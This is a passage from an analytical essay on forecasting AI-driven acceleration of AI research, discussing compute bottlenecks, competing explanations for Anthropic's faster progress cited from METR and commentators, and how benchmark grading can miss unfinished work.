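Overlooked work also reduces how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a forecaster lists 100 hours of tasks in a research project and expects AI to do 95 of them almost instantly. The project would then take five hours, a twentyfold speed-up. If she missed ten hours of coordination that AI can't do, the project really goes from 110 hours to 15, which is about 7.3 times faster. Missing work equal to a tenth of the listed hours cuts the expected speed-up by almost two-thirds. A forecaster who misses such tasks therefore lists too few gaps and expects AI to close them too quickly.

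### Limits on compute for experiments

An engineering team that works several times as fast still has to wait for its experiments. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that when labour speeds up, research is limited instead by cluster time, electricity and the work of checking results.

How much this matters depends on how easily researchers can use extra labour in place of compute. Cotra's Cobb–Douglas function sets no upper limit, since a hundred times the labour gives ten times the rate of discovery. A more general function does set one:

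rate of discovery = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The more negative ρ is, the harder it is to replace compute with labour. If labour grows without limit while compute stays the same, the rate of discovery can rise to at most (½)^(1/ρ) times its original level.

| ρ | Highest possible speed-up from labour alone |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.15 | about 100 times |

The AI Futures Project's median estimate for ρ was −0.15. The 2–3x speed-up in algorithms that Cotra inferred from the METR assessment would be hard to explain if ρ were −1 but quite possible if it were −0.5. With ρ at −0.5, research could accelerate as METR describes and stop accelerating soon afterward.

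Davidson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks the doubled pace is evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, in which extra labour hardly helps. But it doesn't test the moderate views he finds more plausible, in which compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and then progress would depend on bigger training runs no matter how many AI researchers a company had.

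Davidson divides the feedback loop into links and asks what the assessment implies about each. Better AI seems to add much more research labour than he had thought. Extra labour adds slightly more to total research effort than he had expected, and that effort also improves AI slightly more than expected. He now thinks AI will automate research sooner than he had believed and that progress is more likely to keep accelerating afterward, but he thinks the evidence on continued acceleration "could still go either way."

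METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. The AI Futures Project's experience also suggests caution, since adding compute for experiments to its model in December 2025 moved its forecast about a year later.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

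The main sceptical reply to METR accepts that Anthropic's rate of progress doubled but explains it differently. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, the blogger Nostalgebraist points out that the scores of OpenAI's models on the Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody attributed that change to AI doing research, because AI agents weren't yet good enough.

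Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but they showed one of about the same size in late 2025. Nostalgebraist therefore asks why it couldn't be the same gain from reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic later. If AI assistance had doubled the pace a second time, progress at the frontier should now be about four times as fast as the original trend, but each company seems to have sped up only once.

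This would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it covers all developers, because the baseline then includes OpenAI's earlier acceleration. In April, Epoch AI analyzed public data and likewise attributed recent acceleration to reasoning models.

METR's view of how the acceleration began is similar to Nostalgebraist's, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. They disagree about why the faster pace has continued. A new training method could raise the growth rate only once, whereas AI assistance could keep increasing as the models improve. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for favouring AI assistance as the explanation, so Nostalgebraist's explanation remains possible.

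The size of Anthropic's models may also have contributed. In early 2026 the company developed Mythos, a family of models larger than those in its earlier Opus series. A commenter in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the points quite well. The commenter agrees with METR that a jump alone can't explain the data. Mowshowitz similarly says the unreleased models' scores make it hard to argue that the pace returned to normal after Mythos.

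If the pace of AI progress doubles, it offsets the same amount of hidden work this year whether the doubling comes from AI or from a better training method. The cause matters mostly because it affects later progress. If AI is the cause, the acceleration may grow and offset more hidden work in later years, whereas with a better training method the pace may stay at its new level or fall back once developers have used up the easy gains.

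### Faster progress where hidden work is rarest

METR's estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and results that software or a language model can grade. These tasks are the least likely to contain hidden subproblems, because somebody has already decided what a good answer looks like. METR acknowledged that the acceleration might be limited to such tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also cautions that it may not extend to complex real-world work.

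Grading can also miss unfinished work. When METR asked the maintainers of several software projects to review changes written by AI agents that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, the maintainers would have rejected about half of them. A benchmark can therefore count a problem as solved when someone still has work to do on it, and a rising score doesn't show whether that remaining work is shrinking at the same rate.

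Some evidence suggests that AI is also getting better at less clearly defined work. Scores have risen quickly on Anthropic's least specified coding tasks and on whole freelance projects. But neither measure goes back far enough to show whether the improvement has accelerated, and even the freelance projects came with complete briefs. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

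If AI speeds up all kinds of work by 1.7 times, it could offset up to 30 months of work missing from a list like Lifland's. If it speeds up only the work that forecasters can specify in advance, the limit is about 17 months. Both figures are too high for his actual forecast because it already assumed some acceleration.
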